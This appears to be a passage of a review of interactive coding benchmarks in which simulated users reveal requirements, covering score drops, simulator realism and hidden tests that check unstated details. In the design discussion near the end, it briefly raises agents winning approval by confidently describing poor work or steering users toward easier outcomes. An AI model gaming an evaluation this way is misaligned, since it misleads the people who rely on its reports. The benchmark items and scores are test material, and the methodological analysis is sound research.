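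Showing users a draft can bring out wishes that nobody had thought to ask about. *Asuka-Bench*, a web development benchmark, assumes that many requirements become clear only when users react to an intermediate result. Its simulated user turns the results of tests on the running site into feedback for the next round. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user also inspects the agent's workspace. Neither simulated user forms new preferences after seeing the result, so these benchmarks assume that drafts have this advantage but don't demonstrate it.

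Fang and colleagues describe TiCoder, a method that falls between asking the user a question and showing them a draft. It shows generated tests to the user, then uses their feedback to clarify what they want and rank candidate programs. A user who has never thought about "1s1h" may find it easier to accept or reject a sample output than to state a rule about the order of units.

None of these experiments compares questions with drafts directly. A fair comparison would need people with projects of their own, because a simulated user's requirements are set in advance. One group would answer the agent's questions before it wrote any code, and another would spend the same time reviewing a quick draft. Both groups would then use the finished software for a week, and the researchers would count the requirements that came up only then. If questions work better for requirements that users have but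 didn't state, and drafts for those they haven't formed yet, the result should depend on the task, with drafts doing best on pages and other visible work.

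## Benchmarks in which a simulated user reveals requirements

Experiments on clarifying questions usually give the agent a request with a few details missing. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead imitate a longer session. A simulated user opens with a short request, reacts to what the agent produces, and reveals more requirements until it is satisfied or the turns run out. Agents do much worse in some of these benchmarks than when they get all the requirements at once, and better in others. Differences between the simulated users seem to explain much of this variation.

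### Choices in building a simulated user

The benchmarks differ in where the vague opening request comes from. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first message of a real recorded session. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) starts from issue titles in SWE-bench Verified. A language model turns each title into a request and removes details that would let the agent avoid a conversation. King and Flanigan checked every opening by hand and changed 13 percent of them. In *Asuka-Bench*, a model expands a raw request for a website into a detailed requirements document, then condenses that document into a general request. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user reads the full instructions and improvises a short request.

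The simulated users also differ in what they know. For UserSWE, Wu, Luo and colleagues prepare a pool of information about each bug, including a clear and a vague description of the symptom and a right and a wrong idea about its cause. In *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models invent a long series of subtasks for an existing project, and the simulated user requests them as a non-coder, a product manager, a new developer or a software architect would.

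| Benchmark | What the user knows | What leads to a new requirement | What the user can inspect | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-INTERACT | The full instructions, but not the tests | Work that doesn't match the instructions | The code, but it can't run it | The original tests or rubric |
| SWE-Together | What the recorded user wanted, and when they spoke up | A similar situation in the new session | A summary of the agent's work and changes | A language model using a fixed rubric |
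| Asuka-Bench | Which checks failed, and how | A failed check | The running website, through a browser agent | The same checks |
| Dialogue-SWEBench | The issue text | A message from the agent | Nothing | The original tests |
| UserSWE | The pool of information and the test results | A question or a failed test | Test results after every turn | Tests, with language models settling unclear cases |
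| SWE-JOURNEY | The list of subtasks | The user's opinion of the last subtask | The code and test results | Tests written by a language model |

In Asuka-Bench, UserSWE and SWE-JOURNEY, the simulated user's feedback is based on the same kind of checks used for scoring. An agent that keeps getting this feedback has a big advantage over one that gets the full requirements once and then works alone.

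None of the six simulated users is meant to edit the code itself, although real users often do.

### SWE-INTERACT step by step

Raghavendra and colleagues released SWE-INTERACT on June 29, 2026. They hand-picked 25 tasks from each of three single-turn benchmarks (SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas), looking for complex instructions with several layers of requirements. Each task keeps its original code and grading, and only the way the agent receives the instructions changes.

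The simulated user's prompt combines the task's full instructions with rules for playing an expert nitpicker who is busy and dislikes long interviews. The user may not invent requirements, and if the agent asks about something the instructions don't cover, the user leaves the decision to the agent.

The user first describes the task briefly and asks for a quick plan, which it usually approves without much comment. The agent saves the plan, writes a first version and commits it. Whenever the agent sends a message, the user gets a snapshot of the changes and can search the code with commands such as `git` and `grep`. The user then raises one problem, waits for a new commit and raises the next. Its prompt forbids it to work through the instructions like a checklist, but before approving the work, it must look for any externally visible part of the task that hasn't come up yet. When the user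 is satisfied, the agent submits its code for grading.

In one task, the agent has to add stream multiplexing to kcp-go, a Go networking library, so that a single connection can carry several independent streams of data. The user first explains the idea, gives some details of the feature and leaves the file layout to the agent. After reading the agent's plan, the user asks only that the function that creates a session also return an error.

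The agent commits a first version, and the user replies that the configuration is wrong and lists the exact fields it should have. Once the agent has fixed that, the user says the traffic statistics should have exactly six counters, and that those counting bytes should include only the data being sent. After the next commit, the user objects that there are two functions for opening a stream, one of which takes a priority, and asks for a single function that accepts high, normal or low priority. Then the user asks for a method that returns a stream's ID, which must be the same at both ends of the connection.

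All five corrections concern names, fields and functions that other code would use. The simulated user's instructions contained them from the start, and the agent could hardly have guessed that there should be six counters. So the example mainly tests whether an agent can apply a series of exact corrections without breaking earlier work. This can still be difficult. In one failed attempt, the agent knew which bytes to count, but its counter for bytes sent stayed at zero, and the agent removed streams too early.

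### Lower scores at a higher price

Five models attempted each task once with the full instructions and twice with a simulated user, played by Claude Opus 4.7 in one attempt and GPT 5.5 in the other.

| Model | Resolved with full instructions | Resolved with a simulated user (95% confidence interval) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% (18.5–32.1) | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% (20.2–34.3) | $5.09 → $11.80 |
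| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% (12.1–24.2) | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% (9.9–21.2) | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% (13.2–25.7) | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The drop for the two strongest models is too large to be due to chance. With 75 attempts, the same kind of interval for GPT 5.5's score with full instructions is about 37 to 59 percent, entirely above the interval for its score with a simulated user. The published intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they were calculated as if two attempts at the same task were independent. The evidence for the weaker models is less clear. Sonnet's drop is two tasks out of 75, and Kimi usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could raise anything else.

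The cost per solved task rose from about $6 to about $40 for GPT 5.5 and from about $10 to about $44 for Opus 4.8, a much larger increase than in the cost per attempt. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the drop may be different for the latest models.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how much of each task the agents discovered. GPT 5.5 turned the full instructions into a weighted list of goals, and Sonnet 4.6 scored the agent's plan and every commit against it. The best models' plans sometimes covered more than 80 percent of the goals. Almost every model's score fell at the first implementation, partly because Sonnet 4.6 graded plans more leniently than code. Scores rose again as the user gave feedback, and by the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90 percent of the goals on average.

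Sonnet still resolved only 18.7 percent of the tasks, so its main obstacle can't be finding out what the user wants. Nearly all successful solutions scored above 90 percent on goal discovery, but so did many failed ones, since a solution can address every goal and still contain a bug that the tests catch.

A low discovery score can also mean that the agent ignored what the user said. In a task about importing authors into Open Library, an online book catalog, the user opened by asking the agent to add new identifiers to matching records and report conflicts. GPT 5.5's plan covered both requests and scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini's plan missed several details of both and scored 19.

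Raghavendra and colleagues audited 287 failed runs, using GPT 5.5 to assign one or more causes to each. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings made up about 14 percent, and requirements the user never mentioned about 12 percent. The rest were regressions, in which a later change broke something that had worked.

In one example of forgetting, the user wanted a message consumer to get a notification when it lost its role, and later asked for a way to promote another consumer by hand. The agent added manual promotion, but its code didn't notify the consumer that lost its role.

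These labels alone can't explain the drop, because Raghavendra and colleagues didn't label the failures that occurred when the agent had full instructions. GPT 5.5 failed 39 of 75 tasks in that condition and may have forgotten requirements from one long message just as often.

They also measured how much code agents rewrote along the way. If *c*ₜ is the number of lines changed in revision *t*, and *f* is the number of lines changed between the original code and the final version, then

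churn overhead = (Σ*c*ₜ − *f*) / *f*.

An agent whose three revisions change 300, 100 and 100 lines, or 500 in total, for a final difference of 400 lines has an overhead of 25 percent. Opus 4.8 had much less overhead than the other models, and Raghavendra and colleagues see this as a sign of more focused work. But low overhead doesn't show that the code is clean, because an agent can also achieve it by leaving rejected code in place.

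### What happens when the user hands everything over

To find out how much the simulated user's behavior matters, Raghavendra and colleagues removed the rules that made it disclose requirements slowly. This neutral user provides the requirements when the agent asks. In the kcp-go task, it gave a full specification in its first message, approved the plan with one comment about error handling, and approved the finished code in its third message.

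The fair comparison is with the runs in which Opus 4.7 played the nitpicking user, where GPT 5.5 resolved 25.3 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 resolved 22.7 percent. Both resolved 29.3 percent with the neutral user. The table gives these results as tasks solved out of 75.

| Model | Full instructions | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 36 | 22 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
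| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 131 | 86 | 73 |

Most of the loss occurs even when the user readily provides the requirements. GPT 5.5 solved 14 fewer tasks with the neutral user than with the full instructions, and another three fewer with the nitpicking user. Together, the five models solved 45 fewer tasks with the neutral user than with the full instructions, and 58 fewer with the nitpicking user. The difference between the two users, 86 tasks solved against 73, is small enough to be chance.

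Slow disclosure didn't always lower the score. When GPT 5.5 played the nitpicking user instead of Opus 4.7, it spread the requirements over more messages. Sessions with Opus 4.8 as the agent went from about seven exchanges to twelve, but the agent solved 23 tasks, up from 17 and one more than with the neutral user. As agents, Gemini also did better with this user, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet did slightly worse, and Kimi did the same. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more thorough user. In the sessions with Opus 4.8 as the agent, GPT 5.5 ran an average of 90 commands to inspect the work, compared with 19 for Opus 4.7, and conveyed the requirements more completely.

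### Why the timing experiments found no such drop

The ablation helps reconcile SWE-INTERACT with the experiments on late requirements. Giving requirements gradually made little difference in Slinko and colleagues' experiment and was associated with better results in FeatureLoop, but both experiments used requirements prepared in advance. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user is a language model that decides during the session what to mention, how to phrase it and when the work is good enough.

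Rewording probably explains only a small part of the drop. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, it lowered chat models' scores on Python tasks by a few points, and in RealSWE it made no overall difference to bug-fixing performance. But the rewordings in those experiments were carefully written to preserve the content. A simulated user that paraphrases pages of interface details in casual English can more easily change a detail that the tests depend on.

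Omitted details probably matter more. In another Open Library task, the tests call a URL-checking function with one argument and require it to use a built-in list of allowed sites. The user never mentioned that list, so the agent wrote a function that needed two arguments, and the tests failed. Raghavendra and colleagues recognize that such cases are probably benchmark errors.

With a simulated user, GPT 5.5 solved about 17 fewer tasks than with the full instructions. If 12 percent of its failed runs lacked a requirement, that would be about seven failures per 75 tasks. As a rough estimate, omissions could therefore explain up to two fifths of the loss, assuming GPT 5.5 would otherwise have solved all seven tasks. The real share could differ a lot, because the 12 percent refers to labels from all five models, and one run can have several labels.

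The procedure itself may also lower scores. Agents have to get the task through a tool, save a plan, commit each revision and wait for approval. Even with the neutral user, GPT 5.5 took 265 steps per attempt, compared with 109 when it had the full instructions. Approval from a user who can't run the program may lead an agent to stop testing too early.

Forgetting over a long conversation is a less likely explanation for most of the drop. Sessions with the neutral user had about half as many exchanges as sessions with the nitpicking user, but scores were almost as low. Longer conversations may still cause some of the rest, since agents in FeatureLoop sometimes broke requirements they had already met.

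Two further experiments could separate these causes. In one, the simulated user would paste the original instructions verbatim into its first message, while the agent still had to plan, commit and wait for approval. If scores stayed low, the procedure would be responsible. In the other, researchers would give a new agent everything the user said in a finished session, in a single message. If this agent also failed, the messages probably lacked something the tests required; if it succeeded, the first agent must have gone wrong during the conversation. Laban and colleagues included a similar check in their experiment with chat models, but Raghavendra and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

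### Websites and a user who sees what failed

*Asuka-Bench* has 50 web projects. A typical opening request is for a shopping website with a product list, a shopping cart and a user system. The full requirements document covers much more, such as preventing customers from ordering products that are out of stock. The benchmark has 784 checks based on these documents. A browser agent performs them by clicking, filling in forms and looking at the pages. A language model playing the user turns failed checks into feedback, and the coding agent gets three rounds in total. Human annotators agreed with the browser agent on 93 percent of 3,576 judgments.

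In a separate comparison, agents got the full requirements document but only one round. These are the results for four models in Claude Code, as the share of checks passed, weighted by difficulty:

| Model | Full requirements, one round | Vague request, first round | Vague request, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 88.1% |
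| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 70.1% |
| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 76.6% |

The first-round results suggest that agents can infer a lot from a general request. Sonnet passed more than 80% as many checks with the vague request as with the full requirements. A shopping website has many features that almost anyone would expect, so an agent would often build what the full requirements specify without seeing them.

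The final scores don't show that starting with a vague request is better. After the first round, agents given the vague request got reports based on the same checks that determined their score, and two more rounds to fix their work. Agents given the full document got no reports and only one round. A fair test would give both groups the same number of rounds and the same kind of feedback.

After three rounds of feedback, the best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenHands, had passed 90.1 percent of the weighted checks but completed 52 percent of the projects, because a single failed check makes a project incomplete. Sonnet passed every check by the eighth round.

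In Asuka-Bench, the browser agent skips a check if it depends on another that has mostly failed, so the user doesn't report every problem at once. If the product page were broken, the user wouldn't also complain about the cart. *Asuka-Bench* presents this as a better way to give feedback, because agents fixed a larger share of the reported problems. In the second round, for example, GLM-5 fixed 61.8 percent of reported failures, compared with 45.9 percent when the user reported everything.

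But three of the four models tested both ways had better final scores when the user reported everything. GLM-5, for example, scored 83.6 percent with full reporting and 76.6 percent without it. *Asuka-Bench* attributes this to the skipped checks, which earn no credit even if the code is correct. That can account for only about one point of GLM-5's seven-point gap, since its score rises to 77.9 percent when the browser agent also runs the skipped checks. The comparison uses single runs from two versions of the experiment, so it's weak evidence for either method, but it gives little reason to think that agents benefit when a user holds back known problems.

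### The same tasks with different users

SWE-JOURNEY shows how much the type of user can matter. Its 30 tasks have about 20 subtasks each, and 13 models attempted them with each of the four types of user. The score is the share of tests for new functionality that the final code passes.

| Simulated user | Turns per session | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 30.5% |
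| New developer | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.5% |

The new developer and the architect had almost equally long sessions, but agents passed more than twice as many tests with the architect. The harm from gradual disclosure therefore seems to depend much more on what the user says than on the number of turns.

Eleven of the models also attempted the tasks with all the requirements upfront. Each did worse than it had with the architect, but better than with any of the other three users. Deng, Wang and colleagues conclude that interaction can help or hurt. With the architect, an agent gets 26 turns of feedback from a user who can run tests, as in Asuka-Bench. The non-coder can also run tests, but describes problems vaguely and sometimes makes mistaken requests. The simulated user also quits when its confidence in the agent falls to zero, so some sessions may end before the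 agent can finish.

Asking the user more often evidently isn't enough for an agent to score well. Claude Opus 5 asked for input in 55 percent of its turns and passed 52.2 percent of the tests, and Deng, Wang and colleagues suggest that its frequent questions help it. But GPT-5.6 Sol asked in only 19 percent of its turns and passed 51.5 percent, while Hy3 asked almost as often as Opus 5 and passed 38.7 percent.

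In Dialogue-SWEBench, the simulated user can't see the code and only replies to the agent's messages, so asking is almost the only way for the agent to learn what the user wants. King and Flanigan tested three agents on all 500 tasks: the standard OpenHands agent, a version of it prompted to clarify ambiguities, and their own agent. Their agent first writes down the type of issue and the details it needs, marks the missing details as unknown, and asks the user for them.

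| Model | Standard agent | Agent prompted to clarify | Agent with a list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini gained 24.5 points from the list of unknowns and slightly overtook GPT-5, which sometimes asked too many questions. These models are much older than those in the other benchmarks, and current models may need less prompting to ask. The result also depends on the user volunteering nothing. If the user reviewed every commit, an agent that asked few questions would still get many of the missing details.

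UserSWE varies how the simulated user talks from one turn to the next. The user may describe the symptom clearly in one turn, but describe it vaguely and blame the wrong part of the program in another. Wu, Luo and colleagues based the order of these styles on their recorded sessions. Only 19 percent of those sessions opened with both a clear description of the symptom and a correct idea about the cause. Every agent gets the same sequence of styles on a given task.

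Their score rewards agents for needing fewer turns:

score = (K + 1 − k) / K,

where *K* is the maximum number of turns and *k* is the number used. A turn without a code change counts as half, and an unsolved task scores zero. An agent that solves a five-turn task in its second turn therefore scores 0.8.

The researchers repeated 50 single-bug tasks with a user who was always clear and correct about the bug's cause. GPT-6 Astra's average score rose from 0.580 to 0.656 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.668 to 0.688, but Kimi K3's fell from 0.470 to 0.428. With only 50 tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even so, vague and mistaken descriptions seem to lower the newest models' scores, though the effect is much smaller than the score gap between SWE-JOURNEY's architect and its other users.

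The ranking of the leading agents also depended on how many turns they had. Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn, GPT-6 Astra led after eight, and Claude Opus 5 led at most of the turn limits in between. The best choice of agent therefore depends on whether a team wants to leave it alone or expects to correct it several times.

Most simulated users only add to or correct their original request. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) also includes users whose requirements change, and found that agents then broke more previously working code. This preliminary result comes from only 11 tasks.

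### Rebuilding real sessions

SWE-Together stays closest to what real users wanted. Wu, Zhao and colleagues began with 11,260 recorded sessions and kept those with several user messages, substantial code changes by the agent and a public repository. They excluded work that depended on something outside the project, such as a live service. An agent then tried to rebuild each remaining session as a task that others could run. After these steps, 109 sessions remained, just under 1 percent of the original set, including 48 from SWE-chat.

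The later messages in a recorded session can't simply be replayed, because some may no longer make sense, such as a complaint about a bug that the new agent never introduces. For each task, a model therefore works out what the original user wanted and what led to each later message. After every agent turn, the simulated user compares the new situation with this record and either stays silent, which is the default, or sends one message. The message can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to check something outside the project. An agent that already meets an upcoming requirement may never be told about it.

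A language model grades the final code against a rubric with weighted goals, which stays the same for every agent. An attempt passes if it earns at least 85 percent of the weight. Seven models attempted every task twice in the same harness. These are five of them:

| Model | Average attempts passed | Tasks passed both times | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
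| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

The last column counts each explicit correction as 1 and each gentle hint that something may be wrong as 0.2. Across the seven models, those that needed more corrections tended to have lower pass rates (a correlation of −0.92). Wu, Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the idea that stronger agents need less help, though the measure largely builds in this correlation because the simulated user speaks up when the agent's work falls short. The count is more useful for comparing agents with similar pass rates. For example, GLM-5.2 passed slightly less often than GPT-5.5 but needed about as many corrections.

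A perfect score is unrealistic. The code from the original sessions passed only about 78 percent of the 93 tasks for which it was available. About a third of the goals it missed were about how the agent worked, such as whether it found the cause before editing, and finished code doesn't show that.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the simulated user raised the same points as the original user. It covered 71 to 74 percent of the original requests, depending on the agent. Some of the rest were probably unnecessary because the agent had already done the work. Others may be requirements that the simulated user should have mentioned but didn't, as in SWE-INTERACT, and an agent could lose points for missing them.

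SWE-Together has no version in which agents get all the requirements at the start, so it can't show whether gradual disclosure lowers or raises scores. It also covers few sessions in which users were still working out what they wanted, because every task needed a clear goal and a measurable outcome. When a recorded user thought of something new halfway through, the simulated user's notes include it from the first turn. The simulated user can bring up that request at a plausible moment, but it can't respond to the new agent's work by asking for something the original user never mentioned.

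## Whether simulated users and hidden tests measure the right thing

Scores on interactive benchmarks depend on a language model imitating a developer, on requirements written before the session, and on tests that usually come from someone else's solution. Any of these can make an agent's score higher or lower than it should be.

### How simulated users differ from people

Two large studies comparing simulated users with people use τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent handles the customer's requests by changing records in a database. To pass, the agent must leave the database in exactly the expected state.

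Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks.

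The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with American participants. Its average with the simulated customer was 50 percent, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The two averages are close, but they hide larger errors in opposite directions. On tasks the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. Where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it managed only 39.0 percent. Seshadri and colleagues summarize such errors as

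ECE = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human sessions. For the American participants, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks probably landed in the lowest group by chance.

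An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two published scores could easily take a difference like that as evidence of a better agent. The success rate also varied among human users. It was 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

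*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher score than people did.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A person typically asks for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. These are the rates for GPT-4o as the customer:

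| Customer's behavior | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short messages | 29.0% of turns | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues score the match on each behavior as 2 × min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*), where *m* is how often the model shows the behavior and *h* is how often people do. GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 48 out of 100. Their overall index averages the scores for four groups of behaviors with two measures of how well simulated users and people agree on outcomes and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

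The human results aren't a perfect standard either, because the participants were playing customers whose goals the researchers had written. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. A paid participant may forget to ask for a refund that a real customer would remember.

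### Making simulated users more realistic

Giving a simulator a detailed description of the person it plays can help. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for math tutoring or writing documents. GPT-4o then played the users, and the study compared the nine models' ratings in the simulated conversations with the ratings people had given. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When GPT-4o also received a profile of each user's writing style and their knowledge or preferences, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulations cost less than 3 percent as much as the human evaluation.

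However, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to imitate. A benchmark with new tasks has no such conversation. The correlation also measures only whether the simulator ranks the models in the right order. A simulator that rated every model exactly two points too high would still have a perfect correlation.

Training a model to imitate people is another possible remedy, but it has worked poorly so far. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned for user simulation or humanlike behavior. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following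 complex instructions, not to greater realism. They leave training on a separate collection of human conversations to future work.

Prompting simulated users to act more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the error for some groups of people. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

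None of these experiments shows that the remedies work for coding, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to it. In coding, simulated users could even err in the opposite direction. Customers in τ-bench volunteer too much, while SWE-INTERACT instructs its simulated user to withhold requirements. This led to longer sessions and generally lower scores, which Raghavendra and colleagues present as a gain in realism, but a simulated user can also be harder to work with than real developers are.

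Researchers could settle this for coding by having developers attempt some of a benchmark's tasks with the same agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a small set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. SWE-chat's user prompts could help train a simulator, but researchers would still need to check it against different developers.

### What a fixed answer key leaves out

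Participants in the τ-bench studies received their goals in writing, so even the results with people don't cover users who are still working out what they want. Coding benchmarks usually have the same limitation. Their designers need tests that work for every agent, so they fix the requirements before any agent starts and put them in the simulated user's prompt. Anything the simulated user brings up later is therefore a requirement that already existed but had not been stated.

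When users form a requirement only after seeing a draft, the requirement can depend on which draft they saw. The wildcards in Swartout and Balzer's search command are an example. A client who got a simpler search might never have wanted them, so one list of requirements written in advance can't be right for both versions of the project.

The duration parser shows how this can affect a score. Suppose an agent warns the user that reading a bare "60" as seconds would make people's old shortcuts wait a thousand times longer. A maintainer who hadn't thought of the old shortcuts might decide to keep milliseconds, but a simulated user that follows the rubric has to insist on seconds. If the simulated user accepted milliseconds, the agent would lose 8 of the 100 points, or fail the whole task under hidden tests that checked the value. An agent that never noticed the problem would get full marks for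 reading the number as seconds.

Results from τ-bench suggest that answer keys and users can often disagree. When the benchmark counted a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6 percent of the time. When it counted one as a success, people considered it a failure or only partly successful a third of the time. Either the people or the benchmark could be wrong in these cases, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and grading.

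The main argument for fixed requirements is that they make runs comparable. Wu and colleagues argue that a simulated user who improvises "drifts with whichever model it runs on", so two agents no longer face the same task. UserSWE therefore fixes the opening request as well as the pool of information and the sequence of styles. The simulated user answers direct questions first. Otherwise, it raises the most serious failure it can see, then a neglected main requirement, then an edge case. It chooses its own wording.

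SWE-INTERACT gives this concern some support. Its requirements are fixed, but Claude Opus 4.8's score still depended on which model played the user. Scores would probably vary more if the simulated users could also choose their own goals.

Stable goals also seem common in recorded sessions. SWE-chat has few "mind changers", although that label leaves out users who add requirements without changing their overall goal.

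Fixed requirements are reasonable for testing whether agents can collect instructions and carry them out. But an agent's score on such a test doesn't measure how well it helps people decide what they want. Training agents to maximize the score could even discourage them from suggesting something better.

### Designs that allow the goal to change

A benchmark could instead fix the user's tastes and let the requirements depend on what the agent builds. The simulated user could compare two drafts but couldn't describe the best possible program in advance. The benchmark would score the agent by how much this user values the finished program.

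Suppose a user asks for a table of monthly sales but would prefer a chart if they saw one. The table is worth 60 points to them and the chart 90. An answer key based on the request gives the table full marks and the chart nothing. Scoring each result by its value to the user gives the table 60 and the chart 90. The runs remain comparable because every agent still faces the same user values, *u*.

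It is hard to write a *u* that resembles a real person's preferences and that a computer can calculate for programs nobody anticipated. The score should depend on the program, not the simulated user's approval, because an agent could win approval by describing poor work confidently.

A simpler design would accept several outcomes, each with its own tests. In the `:later` example, the user would choose seconds or milliseconds only after seeing a list of sample inputs and outputs. The benchmark would then run the tests for that choice. An agent might learn to steer users toward the easier outcome, so the benchmark's designers would have to make the outcomes about equally hard or report how often each agent reached each one.

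People can also grade the results of their own requests. In SimulatorArena's writing task, participants chose a topic and later rated the finished document, so the researchers needed no answer key. But when two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings of the document differed in 74.2 percent of cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 42.5 percent. A coding benchmark of this kind would therefore need many people per task, and repeating it for every new model would be expensive.

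### When a hidden test rejects a reasonable guess

Hidden tests can also check details on which the user has no view. *TestJack* (2026), which presents a method for auditing coding benchmarks, assumes that a well-formed task satisfies

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

B(T) is the behavior the tests check, B(P) is the behavior the prompt requires, and B(G) is the behavior of the reference solution. The first part means the tests check nothing beyond what the prompt requires. Shortening the prompt shrinks B(P) but leaves B(T) unchanged, so a fair single-turn task can become unfair when the agent gets only a vague request. In an interactive benchmark, the simulated user has to supply the missing requirements, and the one in SWE-INTERACT sometimes didn't.

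Some tasks are unfair even with their full descriptions, because the tests can depend on details the agent could not have known. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that examines test code in five programming languages without running it. The program finds the names, file paths and literal values that the tests depend on and classifies each by whether the agent could have known it. On examples set aside for checking, its precision was 89.2 percent and its recall was 92.9 percent.

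Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and that an agent couldn't infer. Build units (pieces of the project that compile together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4 percent.

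The affected units could also have been harder in other ways, but another experiment shows that hidden names alone can cause failure. When Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the unit's tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases. An agent that does the work correctly but chooses a different name can therefore fail every test in the unit.

Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of agents, as one would expect if hidden names lower every agent's score by a similar amount. But within individual repositories, the tests shifted scores in favor of agents that reproduced the original project's names, which some agents may have learned from the project's code during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports both flawed tests and this kind of leakage.

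Ding also examined four other benchmarks. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by language models, but almost none in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Vague requests created by having a language model summarize complete ones may have the same problem.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look for tests that depend on unstated behavior as well as unstated names. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable fix a competent developer might write from the description would pass the tests. The models saw only the description and the tests, and a task counted as overspecified only if both answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89 percent of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others.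 It flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

In one flagged task, a date field in Django crashes when someone submits a very large year, month or day. The only request in the issue is that the crash be fixed. A developer could reasonably return the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, but the hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0".

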